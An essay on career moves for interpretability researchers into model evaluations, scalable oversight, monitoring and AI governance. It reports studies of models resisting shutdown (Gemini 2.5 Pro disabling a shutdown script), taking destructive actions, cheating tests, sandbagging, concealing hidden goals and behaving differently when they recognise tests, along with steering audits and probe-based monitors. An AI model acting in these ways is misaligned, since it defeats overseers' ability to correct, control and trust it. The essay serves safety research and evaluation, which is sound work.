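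One of the company's own investigations in 2025 went roughly as he would have expected. Researchers gave Gemini 2.5 Pro maths problems and told it that it would be shut down before it could finish them. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when they had asked it to allow the shutdown. The interpretability team read the model's written reasoning, without needing to look at its activations, and found that the model was confused about which instruction took priority. When the prompt made clear that shutdown came first, the model always complied. Palisade, another research group, later found that some OpenAI coding models occasionally resisted even with the clearer instruction, so the explanation may not cover every model.

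Christopher Potts, a Stanford linguist who wants more interpretability research, gave a similar example in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025). When OpenAI's GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic, people noticed the problem in the model's behaviour, and OpenAI fixed it by changing the later stages of training and the system prompt. As far as is publicly known, no analysis of circuits or activations contributed. Potts said he still had no interpretability success story to point to in safety, and that if his livelihood depended on judging a model's risk, he would rely on large teams trying to break it.

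He also said he would invest seriously in interpretability over the long term, because he expected behavioural tests to fail eventually. Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 partly failed later that year. The steering vector that helped was about the simplest interpretability tool, so the case supports employing people who can work with activations more than it supports the years of work on sophisticated methods.

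A second kind of case comes from training. In a project that Nanda's team supervised, Helena Casademunt and Caden Juang tried to stop a model from learning a misleading cue that appeared in every training example. Their rules forbade the usual remedy of adding better data. After several failed attempts, they succeeded by deleting, during training, the parts of the activations that corresponded to the unwanted concept.

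A rule from *principles for picking practical interpretability projects* separates these cases fairly well. Problems that anyone can easily detect from a model's inputs and outputs, such as sycophancy or weak resistance to jailbreaks, are better left to standard machine learning. By this rule, the value of another interpretability researcher depends on how many problems can't be detected that way, or remain after the standard fixes. That number rises as models get better at recognising tests. A newcomer who plans to use interpretability on a problem that better training data would solve will probably add very little.

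*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* (2026) argues that pragmatic researchers get the worst of both approaches, because they do the extra work of studying internals and then have to beat simpler methods that don't require it. The projects that survive are the ones that beat those methods, and they may not be the ones that explain anything. The post's example is NLAs, a recent technique in which one language model describes another's activations in words. The description might include thoughts that the activations don't contain, and nobody can trace which part of an activation produced which part of the description. The post recommends that researchers commit either to understanding models or to improving a measurement.

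Judging every project by a metric is a real danger, because a team that does so will drop any project whose benefits come later. But some proxy tasks measure understanding directly, such as finding a hidden goal or predicting which small change to a prompt will stop a model from acting deceptively. The pragmatic researcher is also at a disadvantage only where simpler methods work. For the Sonnet tests, Nanda's team could not think of a method it expected to work better than steering.

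### Whether interpretability can catch a deceptive model

Many people enter interpretability to detect deception. A deceptive model can give its testers the answers they want, but its computations would presumably be harder to fake. Amodei compares relying on behaviour alone to finding out whether someone is a terrorist by asking them. Nanda used to believe that interpretability was the only realistic route to highly reliable safeguards, but had changed his mind by 2025.

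His reasons apply even to models that aren't trying to hide anything. Current tools miss some concepts and misdescribe others, and researchers have no known correct answers to check them against. Finding a deceptive mechanism would be strong evidence of deception, but failing to find one proves little, because it might be in the part nobody has explained. Anthropic had found over 30 million features (the concepts an autoencoder picks out) in Claude 3 Sonnet, while Amodei thought that even a small model might contain a billion. If so, Anthropic had found about 3% of them. A capable model might also learn to organise its computations in ways the tools can't read.

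Nanda thinks behavioural tests have equally serious faults. He expects neither approach to give something like a 99.9% chance of preventing a catastrophe from systems much more intelligent than people. He still wants to invest in interpretability as one safeguard among several. But for the first systems powerful enough to be dangerous, he would probably start with options that take fewer resources, such as having another model read a system's written reasoning.

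Anthropic's stated goal is for interpretability to detect most model problems reliably by 2027. That goal is much less demanding, and a person could expect Anthropic to reach it and still agree with Nanda. Amodei also makes an argument that Nanda's objections don't refute, because it only requires interpretability to be independent and moderately reliable. He in effect compares training a model to behave well with studying for an exam, and interpretability with a hidden exam paper, because it is a check that training has had no chance to influence. To keep the check independent, the company must avoid training the model on the check's findings, and should not consult it too often while adjusting the training.

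An internal check can miss more dangerous models than a second behavioural test would and still help more, if its mistakes are unrelated to those of the first test. Suppose, using invented figures, that a behavioural test misses 10% of dangerous models. Adding an internal check that misses half of all dangerous models, but whose mistakes are unrelated to the test's, reduces the share that gets through to 5%. A second behavioural test might miss only 20% of dangerous models overall. But if models that recognise one test usually recognise the other, it might miss 80% of those the first test missed, and 8% would still get through.

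This supports having enough interpretability researchers to check every important model and to keep improving the checks as models change. It doesn't show that the field needs many more, and the case would be weaker if the internal check and the behavioural tests missed the same failures. Nanda's argument is a reason not to join the field in the hope of eventually certifying that a superintelligent system is safe, but it is a weak objection to joining just to catch some failures that other people's tests miss.

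### The case for basic understanding

Researchers pursuing ambitious interpretability have not accepted the pivot as a verdict on their work. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, responded that the field had found increasingly simple circuits that faithfully reproduce what a model does. He cited his group's work on circuit sparsity, which trains models with most of their connections set to zero so that the part responsible for a task is small enough to read. He thinks that understanding a mechanism makes it much easier to work out what is going on. His results bear on whether full understanding is possible in principle, but they do not yet answer the objection about cost, since leading models are not built this way.

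Potts defends deep theory on historical grounds, arguing that deep causal theories always lead to new techniques and products in the end. Epidemiologists, for example, rely on genetics, and structural engineers rely on models of wind shear. He adds that someone who prefers to wait and see should hope that others are willing to do the theory. This is a good reason for the field to keep some theorists, but a weaker reason for the next person to become one, because how much they add depends on how many there already are.

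Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, went further in the comments on Google DeepMind's essay and objected to its whole way of reasoning. He argued that the benefits of important breakthroughs are rarely predictable, and that Newton or Darwin could not have justified their work by its likely effects within ten years. He sorted safety work into three groups: work that mainly aims at political outcomes, engineering that makes models somewhat better behaved, and science that might reveal something fundamental about intelligence. He put ambitious interpretability in the third group. He feared that pragmatic interpretability would aim for the second and drift into the first, producing evidence to persuade politicians and company leaders.

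Ngo thought mechanistic interpretability and agent foundations (the mathematical study of goal-directed systems) were about the only parts of AI safety that seemed robustly good. He was unsure whether evaluations and nearly all governance work were good, bad, or had effects that cancelled out. His view corresponds to a weight near zero on evaluations in the model. With that weight, the next person should go into interpretability however crowded it is.

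Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, disagreed about the value of engineering. He thought most progress came from incremental work, and that such work on AI reduced risk substantially in expectation. He also thought any part of the field had at least a 10% chance of making things worse. He found Ngo's position odd because Ngo put the probability of catastrophe below 50%. Shah thinks of the chance of success as an S-shaped curve, where improvements matter most in the middle. On the standard logistic curve, a small improvement raises the chance of success about five times as much at 50% as at 5% or 95%. Someone who thinks the outcome is uncertain should therefore expect many modest improvements to help. Ngo could avoid this conclusion by arguing that people can't tell which changes are improvements, which is close to what he says about evaluations.

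His confidence that interpretability is robustly good is harder to defend. To rebut the claim that interpretability never improves AI, Potts cites the discovery of induction heads, which led to better designs for state-space models, an alternative to the usual language-model architecture. *A Rocket–Interpretability Analogy* would count the same discovery as harm, because it helps companies build more powerful systems sooner. Segerie had the same worry, and thought insights into a model's structure would be easier to use for efficiency than for oversight. Another commenter reminded Ngo that curiosity had driven much of the progress in AI that safety researchers now worry about. If possible side effects count against evaluations, they also count against interpretability, and they may count more against basic discoveries that anyone can use than against a better way to test Claude.

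The arguments for staying in interpretability therefore support different jobs. Amodei's idea of an independent check is a reason to examine new models before release, which is close to what Nanda's team now recommends. Ngo's argument favours fundamental work and gives the people doing it no reason to follow Nanda. By Ngo's standards, a researcher who spends her days tuning probes to beat a benchmark is doing the wrong kind of interpretability work.

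## Moving to evaluations or scalable oversight

Evaluators already do the independent checking of new models that Amodei describes, so anyone persuaded by his idea has a reason to consider evaluations. It is harder to judge how much an interpretability researcher would add there, and how soon. Google DeepMind's list of interpretability's strengths has five main items: working with model internals, deep dives into a behaviour, testing hypotheses, qualitative insight, and unsupervised discovery, which means finding things nobody thought to look for. Evaluators use all five but need some far more often than others.

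### Where evaluators use the five skills

Skill with model internals matters most when a model's answers don't reliably show what it can do or tends to do, as when it recognises a test or is sandbagging. In an essay on how interpretability can help other safety work, Google DeepMind recommends steering to suppress recognition of tests, and thinks that methods based on internals may also detect or prevent sandbagging. More realistic tests help for now, but the team expects models to eventually recognise those too.

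A minority of evaluation research addresses these problems. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Evals* (2025), a web page with the same categories as Arb Research's review, lists 183 evaluation papers. About a quarter, 45, study deception, scheming (covertly pursuing a goal the developers did not intend), sandbagging, hidden messages, or whether models know they are in a test. Another 61 measure capabilities, such as working alone on long tasks or knowing how to make weapons, and 57 are attacks on models. A researcher whose main strength is analyzing activations fits the first group well but would have to learn different skills for most of the other work.

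Evaluators need in-depth investigations when a test returns an alarming result. Suppose a coding model puts a security hole into the software that monitors it. The developer should react very differently if the model was trying to escape supervision than if it misread an instruction. Google DeepMind's team wants interpretability researchers to take on such incidents because gathering evidence for or against one explanation of one action is much easier than proving that a model is safe in general. Anthropic did something similar in its June 2026 assessment of Claude Mythos 5. The model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal, and the company's interpretability analyses indicated that it was aware at the time that they were transgressive, which a test that only counted the actions would have missed.

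Skill at testing hypotheses carries over to work that doesn't involve a model's activations. In activation patching, a researcher changes one internal quantity and holds the rest fixed. To find out why a model failed a test, she can do the same to the prompt, altering one phrase at a time until the behaviour changes. In the conference talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) said that people in the field had learned from hard experience how many confounders turn up in explanations of real model behaviour. Experimental psychologists learn this too, so the skill makes an interpretability researcher a good evaluator but doesn't give her much advantage over other applicants with scientific training.

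Qualitative insight means finding the few factors that drove a particular response, which is close to what evaluators do when they read transcripts. Nanda's team used language models as graders to search the training transcripts of Gemini 3 Pro for odd behaviour. They found some cases where the model recognised tests and some apparent frustration, including a table-flipping emoticon. The search did not require access to activations, and the team found it much less productive until they had decided what to look for.

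Evaluators need unsupervised discovery least often. Most evaluations begin with a known concern, such as whether a model can help someone make a weapon, and a sparse autoencoder adds little in those cases. A sparse autoencoder helps when evaluators suspect that a model has changed during training but don't know how.

### What an interpretability researcher would have to learn

Evaluators spend much of their week on agent scaffolds, the software through which a model uses tools and works on long tasks. Existing interpretability methods explain little of these long runs, so a researcher used to small models and short prompts has to learn the software and a new way experiments can fail. An agent may score zero because it lacks the ability or because a broken tool stopped it at the second step.

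Task design is harder to pick up from papers. A good task has an answer that graders can check, no shortcut to a high score, and enough realism that the model treats it as ordinary work. Developers would like language models to write their tests, but models can often recognise text that another model wrote, which rules out most easy ways of making alignment tests. A researcher who knows how a model represents "this is a test" may be able to notice a bad task, but she would still need to learn what realistic material looks like, such as a bank's internal emails.

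METR's time horizon depends on human baselines, which interpretability researchers rarely need. Suppose five skilled people take 2, 3, 4, 9 and 12 hours to finish a task. The median is four hours and the mean is six, so a model that completes the task looks more impressive if the evaluator uses the mean. The evaluator also has to decide who counts as skilled, how much to pay them, and what to do about people who give up.

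Elicitation means getting the best performance a model is capable of by changing the prompt, the tools, the number of attempts or the training. Evaluators who do this badly report that a model can't do something that a more persistent user will soon get it to do. An interpretability researcher knows some useful techniques, such as forcing a model to begin its answer with particular words, but is less likely to have spent weeks improving an agent that fails for mundane reasons.

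All of this depends on software engineering. Interpretability researchers write a lot of code, but code for one experiment only has to work once, while evaluation code has to run on new models, under deadlines, with other people debugging it.

On McAleese's headcounts, and assuming both fields are equally important, the next interpretability researcher adds roughly 82% as much as the next evaluator. The probe researcher therefore contributes more by moving if she keeps more than 82% of her productivity. If retraining halves her productivity for a year and she then works at full speed, she averages 75% over two years and 83% over three, so the move is worthwhile only if she stays for about three years. If the new post uses her probes from the first month, the move is worthwhile immediately. This calculation leaves out who else would take the job. It also values a year of work in 2027 the same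 as one in 2029, which people who expect dangerous systems soon would dispute.

### The audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5

The best evidence that interpretability skills transfer is a steering experiment that raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's misalignment rate from 0% to about 8%, though Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* gives a more complicated account than those two figures.

Anthropic's main test had 100 "honeypots", invented situations in which a model has a motive and an opportunity to misbehave. In one, the model plays a company assistant that has leaked confidential techniques and learns that it could delete the evidence during a maintenance window when nobody is logging its actions. Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved in none of the 100, but in over 80% of them it wrote that the situation looked like a test.

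To find what had changed during training, the researchers first trained a sparse autoencoder on the model's middle layer and compared an early version of the model with the final one. On the misalignment tests, features for fake, fictional or machine-generated content were among those whose activity had grown most. On ordinary documents, feature activity had changed very little. Unsupervised discovery was useful here because the researchers did not have to guess in advance that they should look for "fake or suspicious content".

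They then assembled 14 vectors that might represent the model's recognition that it was being tested. Ten came from the sparse autoencoder and four from pairs of prompts, such as "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario". The researchers steered the model away from each vector in turn and repeated the tests.

| Test | Sonnet 4.5 | Sonnet 4.5, highest rate with steering | Sonnet 4, the earlier model |
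|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypots (100 prompts) | 0% | 8–9% | about 11% |
| Research sabotage (50 prompts) | 0% | a few percent | over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 0% | 0% | – |

The 8% is therefore the worst result from 14 attempts on one of three tests. Most vectors gave rates of zero or between 1% and 5%. The honeypots are not a random sample of the situations that matter, and even if they were, 8 failures in 100 would be compatible with a true rate from about 4% to 15%. Nanda told his audience that Sonnet had simply realised when it was being tested. Anthropic concluded that recognition explained part of the improvement over earlier models and that the rest was real. The sabotage result supports Anthropic's conclusion, since a rise from zero to a few percent leaves Sonnet 4.5 far below its predecessor's 40%.

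It is also unclear what the steering did to the model. As a control, Anthropic steered along ten randomly chosen autoencoder features and saw no misbehaviour, which is evidence against the idea that any strong push makes a model misbehave. But the control features matched the other autoencoder features in size, while the vectors made from pairs of prompts varied in size. According to Google DeepMind's team, the best method was a vector from a single pair, so the control is a looser comparison for the vector behind the headline figure. Anthropic also acknowledged that a vector might combine recognition of tests with something like ethical behaviour, so that removing one removed the other, but thought this unlikely because the prompts never mention good or bad conduct. In the example where the steered model deleted the incriminating files, it did so without any of the reasoning that usually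 comes with such an act, and Anthropic thought the steering might have impaired its thinking.

Controls of this kind are difficult to get right. In *SteerCheck*, Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) steered a smaller model, Qwen3-14B, with a vector meant to make it less sycophantic. They compared it with 320 random directions, scaling every vector so that it disturbed the model's output on unrelated text by the same amount. The real vector had a larger effect than any of the random ones. This is a weak test, because a random direction in a space with thousands of dimensions is almost always nearly perpendicular to the one being tested. For a harder comparison, they rebuilt the vector 320 times from the same pairs of examples, randomly swapping which member of each pair counted as positive. Four of the rebuilt vectors beat the original, enough for it to fail the threshold they had set in advance. But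 those four pointed in almost the same direction as the original, so they were hardly independent controls. Luo and colleagues did not examine Anthropic's audit, but their results suggest that beating random vectors is not enough to show that steering worked through the intended concept.

Evaluation teams need interpretability researchers for their experience in choosing several vectors, noticing when the results disagree, and designing controls to find out why. The winning method itself is simple, and any competent machine-learning engineer could learn in an afternoon to subtract one set of activations from another. But all 14 vectors reduced how often the model mentioned being tested, and only some changed its behaviour. An engineer who tried one vector, saw the mentions of testing disappear and stopped there might have reported that recognising a test made no difference to the model's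 behaviour.

One or two interpretability researchers per evaluation team may be enough. The audit supports hiring someone who has done a lot of steering, but it gives little reason to think evaluators need a whole department working on better feature dictionaries.

Steering also can't make an unrealistic test realistic. Anthropic wrote that even a perfect understanding of how a model behaves in contrived scenarios would not show how it behaves in real ones, and called for better testbeds. Building them requires skill in task design, which the interpretability researcher has yet to learn.

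### How the method has fared since

Anthropic repeated the exercise on Claude Opus 4.6 in 2026 and reported on a wider set of tests, including one of biology knowledge. *Claude Opus 4.6*, a post by the blogger thezvi, quotes the main finding that steering produced "modest increases" in some kinds of misbehaviour, chiefly cooperation with harmful instructions, and had little effect elsewhere. Steering made the model mention being tested less often but had much less effect on its unstated recognition of tests.

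That unspoken recognition is the larger problem. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) studied it in six open models, using a probe built from 16 pairs of prompts. One prompt in each pair told the model it was talking to a real user, and the other told it that it was talking to an AI evaluator. When the probe was given a random real conversation and a random question from an honesty benchmark, it could tell which was which more than 70% of the time at the best layer of every model, where guessing would give 50%. Yet at least 93.9% of the models' answers to the benchmark contained no sign that they had noticed a test. The probe's score for a prompt also barely predicted whether the model would mention being tested.

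An evaluator who only counts how often a model mentions tests could therefore miss a good deal. The probe may miss things too, since 70% is far from reliable and real conversations differ from benchmark questions in style and subject. At several layers, especially in the Olmo models, it did worse than guessing. Still, in the models where they tried it, Heidari and colleagues increased mentions of tests by steering along the probe's direction, so the direction has some connection with what the models write. Researchers who have trained probes will recognise these difficulties, which evaluation teams now face with each new model.

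### What access to internals adds to an audit

In the Sonnet case nobody knew the right answer. Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic avoided that problem in 2025 with the hidden-goal contest mentioned earlier, published as *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a model to exploit errors in the system that scores its answers during training, and to conceal that it was doing so. Four teams who had not been told the goal tried to find it. The three that could examine the model's parameters and training data succeeded, while the one that could only send the model prompts failed.

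This is weaker evidence for interpretability than it looks, because the experiment varied access to the model's internals and to its training data together. The successful teams had both, and some of them made progress by searching the data. Google DeepMind's team thinks the search was too easy, because a small fraction of the documents were obviously suspicious and some solutions amounted to an elaborate text search. A real developer might have no such documents to find. Four teams are also too few to separate the effect of access from differences in skill.

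In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made the comparison on a larger scale by replacing the human teams with an AI agent. They trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, favouring Russia's geopolitical interests or inventing citations. They also trained the models not to confess. The agent, which ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools (896 investigations per set) and then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour.

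With ordinary chat alone, the agent found the behaviour 35.5% of the time. The best tools did not use the model's internals. One of them, text completion, has the model continue raw text outside the usual conversational format, where it may reveal things it would hide as an assistant. Success rose to 58.0% when another model generated a varied set of prompts for this tool. Without those prompts, text completion did no better than chat, and the agent never used it in two thirds of the investigations where it was available.

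White-box tools, which read or change a model's activations, had mixed results that depended on how Sheshadri and colleagues had trained the target:

| How the target learned its behaviour | Training against confession | White-box tools | Black-box tools with generated prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents describing it | Weaker | 46.9%, against 40.2% with chat alone | Text completion reached 86.6% |
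| Documents describing it | Stronger | 3.5 points worse than chat alone | Text completion reached 82.6% |
| Conversations showing it | Weaker | About the same as chat alone | Modest gains |
| Conversations showing it | Stronger | 3.8 points worse than chat alone | Gains of 2.1 points at most |

The agent sometimes had the right evidence and failed to use it. One target cheated at programming problems by writing code that passed only the known test cases. Sparse autoencoders revealed features for the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles. Sparse autoencoders did help in another case, where the agent found a bias against AI regulation in eight of 16 attempts, compared with one of 16 using chat alone. With the best black-box tools, it found the bias in 15 of 16.

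These results are evidence against the view that an evaluator with access to internals will usually beat one without, but weaker evidence against hiring interpretability researchers. The investigator was a small model with a limited budget, and a person who has spent two years reading features might have understood the clue about programming problems at once. The hidden behaviours were also artificial additions to a single base model, Llama 3.3 70B, and Sheshadri and colleagues warn that natural misbehaviour may be more diffuse. They also cite a sandbagging experiment in which auditors who could only prompt the models failed to identify the underperforming ones.

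In AuditBench, turning a raw method into something an investigator can use took several rounds of filtering and testing, and the choice of scaffold mattered as much as the method. An interpretability researcher will probably help auditors more by making an existing way of reading activations usable than by inventing another. That work needs most of the engineering skills she is likely to lack.

### What scalable oversight demands

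Weak-to-strong generalisation tests whether a strong model trained on a weaker model's labels can become more accurate than the weaker model. Researchers train the weak model on correct answers, use it to label new examples, and then train the strong model on those labels, including the wrong ones. They compare the result with the same strong model trained on correct answers. Suppose the weak model is right 60% of the time, the strong model trained on correct answers 90%, and the strong model trained on the weak labels 78%. Training on the weak labels has then recovered 18 of the 30 points between the weak model and the strong model trained on correct answers, or 60% of the gap.

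To run this experiment at a relevant scale, a team has to train several large models many times, which takes computing power and people who know how to manage it. Few interpretability researchers have done training on that scale, but they can leave the strong model unchanged and train a probe on its activations using the weak model's labels. If the probe is right more often than the labels were, the strong model already represented the answer and the labels only helped the probe find it. Our probe researcher could run this version within a week.

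Moving to debate research is a bigger change. In debate, two copies of a model argue for opposing answers, and training rewards the copy that a weaker judge prefers. This training is unstable and expensive, and a team has to watch for debaters that learn to persuade the judge without being right. The theory comes largely from computational complexity, the study of which problems a limited checker can verify, and interpretability work provides little preparation for this theory.

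When the judges are people, the researcher also has to run a study with human subjects, as in the Google DeepMind fact-checking study described earlier. She needs ethical approval, clear instructions, fair pay and enough participants. To have a good chance of detecting an improvement in accuracy from 80% to 83%, she would need about 2,700 independent judgements in each group, and more if each participant made many of them. A psychologist or survey statistician would adapt to this work faster than she would.

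Interpretability researchers have more to offer in monitoring, where developers supervise a model while it works. Suppose a model takes a million harmless actions and ten harmful ones. A monitor that catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones produces about 10,000 false alarms. A probe uses little enough compute to screen every action, and a slower model that uses more compute can then review the flagged actions. Google DeepMind's team suggests using probes for the first stage and agents to investigate why the model acted as it did in cases that remain suspicious. The team also wants interpretability researchers to help keep a model's written reasoning useful for supervision. Supervisors now read this reasoning for signs of trouble, but a change in training could make it misleading.

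The same team sees its comparative advantage in AI control as limited, since most of the agenda concerns the design of the whole supervision system. Judging by what the work requires, an interpretability researcher who wants to contribute soon should usually prefer evaluations to debate, with monitoring as the main exception.

### Who wants evaluators

Among the vacancies described earlier, the AI Security Institute's post suits interpretability researchers far better than METR's, and developers' own documents suggest that the need for such people is growing. In its Sonnet 4.5 report, Anthropic recommended making white-box audits a standard part of testing before release. It later found that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being tested significantly more often than earlier models did, and in its Mythos 5 report it described that model's recognition of tests as significant and not always put into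 words. Each new model that recognizes tests adds to evaluators' work.

AI companies' promises could create jobs outside the companies. In September 2026 Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded third-party evaluators, meaning outside experts who work within the company, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to match him. Neither promise translates directly into a number of jobs, but if four large developers each took in five people, that would make 20 jobs, a fifth of the number of evaluators McAleese counted in 2025. Those jobs would be hard to fill quickly because the field has few experienced people, and the companies would probably want evaluators who already knew how to work with the internals of a large model.

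State legislation is another source of demand. Illinois's SB 315 includes audit duties, and California's AB 1405 concerns a registry of AI auditors. A legal duty creates steadier demand than a promise, because a company can't drop it when a release is late. But the kind of work it creates depends on what counts as an audit. If an auditor only has to confirm that a developer followed its own published procedures, the job will go to accountants and compliance lawyers. If the auditor has to judge whether the safety tests measured anything, somebody on the team must understand problems like the one with Sonnet 4.5. A researcher drawn to this legislation should read its definition of an audit before she retrains.

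### Whether evaluators lack access more than staff

One objection to moving is that evaluators already have enough people but lack the access and influence to use them. Suppose an outside group has enough staff to test eight models a year, but developers give it access to only six. Another evaluator would help it test each model a little more thoroughly, but wouldn't let it test a seventh. If developers gave it access to twelve, the new hire would help it test more models.

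The Sonnet audit is the clearest support for the objection. Anthropic's researchers had the activations of an unreleased model and a version of it from earlier in training. Fortune (2025) reported that Apollo Research, which also tested the model, could not rule out that the low deception rates it found were "at least partially driven by its evaluation awareness." Apollo's staff could see the problem, but more staff working from the model's answers alone would have found it hard to settle. One person able to steer the model might have made progress. Heidari and colleagues mention a more drastic case, in which an outside evaluator declined to give an assessment of a frontier model because the model so often wrote that it was being tested.

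Control over a model's input matters as well as access to its internals. The best tools in AuditBench don't use activations, but they require control over the exact format of the input text, which an ordinary chat window doesn't allow. A developer could give outside evaluators that control without sharing the model's parameters. This is a smaller concession than full access, and it would let evaluators with no background in interpretability do better work.

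A shortage of staff does limit the field in other places. METR already struggles to run evaluations fast enough, and more access would only lengthen its queue. If the companies keep their word, the embedded posts would turn a shortage of access into a shortage of people. Until then, an interpretability researcher who wants to use her main skill should look first at places that already have access to internals, which are the developers, government institutes with agreements to test models before release, and outside groups that study open models. An outside group that can only prompt models has more use for a good engineer.

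Influence is harder to assess, because evaluators seldom learn what would have happened without them. After the steering audit, Anthropic still judged Sonnet 4.5 very likely to be one of the most trustworthy systems yet released, and released it. The audit did affect later practice, as the company repeated it on Opus 4.6 and published the results. This record offers little support to an evaluator who hopes to stop a dangerous release and more to one who hopes to change how developers test their models, though the people who did so here worked inside the company. Before accepting a post, the probe researcher could ask the employer which of its findings in the past year led a developer to change something, and whether she would be allowed to see the next model's activations.

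## Moving to technical governance

Outside evaluators usually see only what a developer agrees to show them. But since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has let the European Commission demand documents, run its own evaluations and request access to the most advanced models. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) puts the maximum fine at 3% of a company's worldwide turnover, or €600 million for a company with a turnover of €20 billion.

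The European Commission's AI Office handles enforcement. In the year before its powers took effect, it held what the Commission calls technical compliance dialogues, meant to improve how developers assess and reduce risks. It sent its first formal requests for information in late August. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, one set covered model security, independent outside evaluations and monitoring after release. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data. If the answers are inadequate, the Office can run its own evaluation of the model.

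Someone has to judge those answers. Suppose a developer replies that its model did not misbehave in any of 100 tests. A lawyer can check whether the company ran the tests it promised. An official who knows the audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 would also ask how often the model wrote that it was being tested, and how it behaved when researchers suppressed that recognition.

### Regulation, standards, verification and advice

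In July 2026 the European Commission invited applications for about 40 contract posts to enforce the AI Act. According to its *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026), "technology specialists" build benchmarks, evaluate models, investigate suspected breaches alongside lawyers, follow the market, and deal with companies and national authorities. The skills listed for them include interpretability, red-teaming and safety monitoring.

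Drafting standards takes statistics as well as law. The AI Act obliges developers of the most advanced models to assess and mitigate systemic risks, but that obligation doesn't specify how many tests they must run. Suppose a drafter proposes that developers must show a misbehaviour rate below 1%. A model that passes 100 independent tests without a failure could still have a true rate of about 3%, at the usual 95% confidence level, so the drafter would have to require about 300 clean tests. The drafter must also account for models that can distinguish tests from real use, because running more tests that a model can detect adds little evidence. An interpretability researcher would spot this second problem quickly, but would know less about how to get companies and governments to agree on a wording.

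Verification means checking a claim without trusting whoever makes it. For example, a government that restricts exports of AI chips may want to know where a particular chip is. An inspector's server could send the chip a challenge that only that chip can sign. Light travels 3,000 km in 10 milliseconds, so a chip that replies within that time can be at most 1,500 km from the server, because the signal has to go there and back. The scheme fails if the owner can copy the chip's secret key to another machine, so most of the difficulty lies in hardware security. Reuel and colleagues, who match open problems to their readers' backgrounds, recommend work on chip location to people who know cryptography or hardware. For people in applied machine learning, they suggest 12 problem areas, including reliable evaluations, outsiders' access to models and predicting how AI will develop, but none in verification.

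Advisers to legislators deal with questions that are partly technical and partly about money. In 2026 Representative Jay Obernolte proposed an amendment to raise funding for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the main American testing body and part of the Commerce Department, to $100 million a year. The Trump administration has since renamed the centre the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that Obernolte withdrew the amendment, saying that nobody could yet know exactly what the centre would need. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, from July 2026, attributes the withdrawal to a House rule that caps such increases. An adviser who had run evaluations could have helped with the estimate by working out how many models the centre should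 test each year and how many people and how much computing power each test takes. Obernolte and a colleague have also drafted a bill under which CAISI would license the organisations that audit AI models, and somebody would have to decide what a licensed auditor must be able to do.

### What hiring managers find missing

MATS Research interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025, only a few of them about governance. The main gap for governance posts was policy knowledge combined with direct government experience. Many technically strong candidates did not know which agencies exist, what regulators can do, or how Congress differs from the executive branch.

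Much of this knowledge is tacit. Suppose the probe researcher finds a flaw in a draft testing rule and writes a careful paper about it. The paper won't affect the rule if the consultation closed a month earlier, or if the official who reads it has no say over the rule. An experienced official would have known whom to contact and when. The people MATS interviewed thought candidates learn this from mentors and internships in government, and that a placement in a congressional office, agency or think tank is far more useful than a solo policy project. They also wanted people who write clearly for non-experts, work with opponents and accept partial wins.

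*Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, a spring 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reviews about three years of writing on hiring in the field and describes requirements other than ability. Work on American policy usually means living in or near Washington, and work on EU policy means Brussels. Some public-sector jobs require a particular citizenship or a security clearance, and others require a degree in law or public policy. The post also mentions unpublished data that suggests strong demand for people who combine technical and policy knowledge, and for experienced political operators.

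The evidence for that demand is thin. The post's writer, who had been in the field for four months, found almost no public information about what governance organisations need, and the fullest public account dated from 2023. The writer lists 15 to 20 fellowships that prepare people for governance work and guesses that they produce several hundred graduates a year. At least a few of the fellowships admitted fewer people than they had room for, which might mean that too few applicants met the basic requirements. Several hundred graduates would still far outnumber the 40 positions in Brussels, so a newcomer who offers only enthusiasm for policy will face plenty of competition, though someone with two years of research on model internals will face less.

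### Which posts suit an interpretability researcher

An interpretability researcher could be useful immediately as a technology specialist in the AI Office. She would evaluate models and examine developers' claims while lawyers handled the procedure. The Commission prefers candidates with knowledge of EU policy and enforcement experience but does not require either. The AI Security Institute's research posts suit her for the same reason. One of its spring 2026 advertisements, ResumeGeni's *Agentic AI Risk Modelling and Mitigations*, offered ample computing power and opportunities to publish.

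Nearly all the work an interpretability researcher could do in these posts from the first month is evaluation. The posts differ from a job at METR mainly in who employs her and what her employer can do with the results. A researcher who has decided that evaluations suit her can therefore choose between a nonprofit, a company and a government without learning a new subject for the government post. If she finds evaluation dull, she will probably find it dull at a regulator too.

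She would need a year or more to become good at drafting standards, advising legislators or managing relations between technical staff and ministers. In 2025 the AI Security Institute advertised for a technical engagement lead. JobLeads' *Technical Engagement Lead- Strategic Awareness* lists relevant research and experience of explaining AI to non-specialists among the requirements, but not a doctorate. The probe researcher would have the research record but would probably have to gain the experience of explaining AI. Similarly, to audit compliance with the AI Act, she would have to know what counts as evidence in a dispute with a company's lawyers as well as in a scientific paper. Her research experience would help her judge the content in these jobs, but at first she would be worse than a competent official at getting anything adopted.

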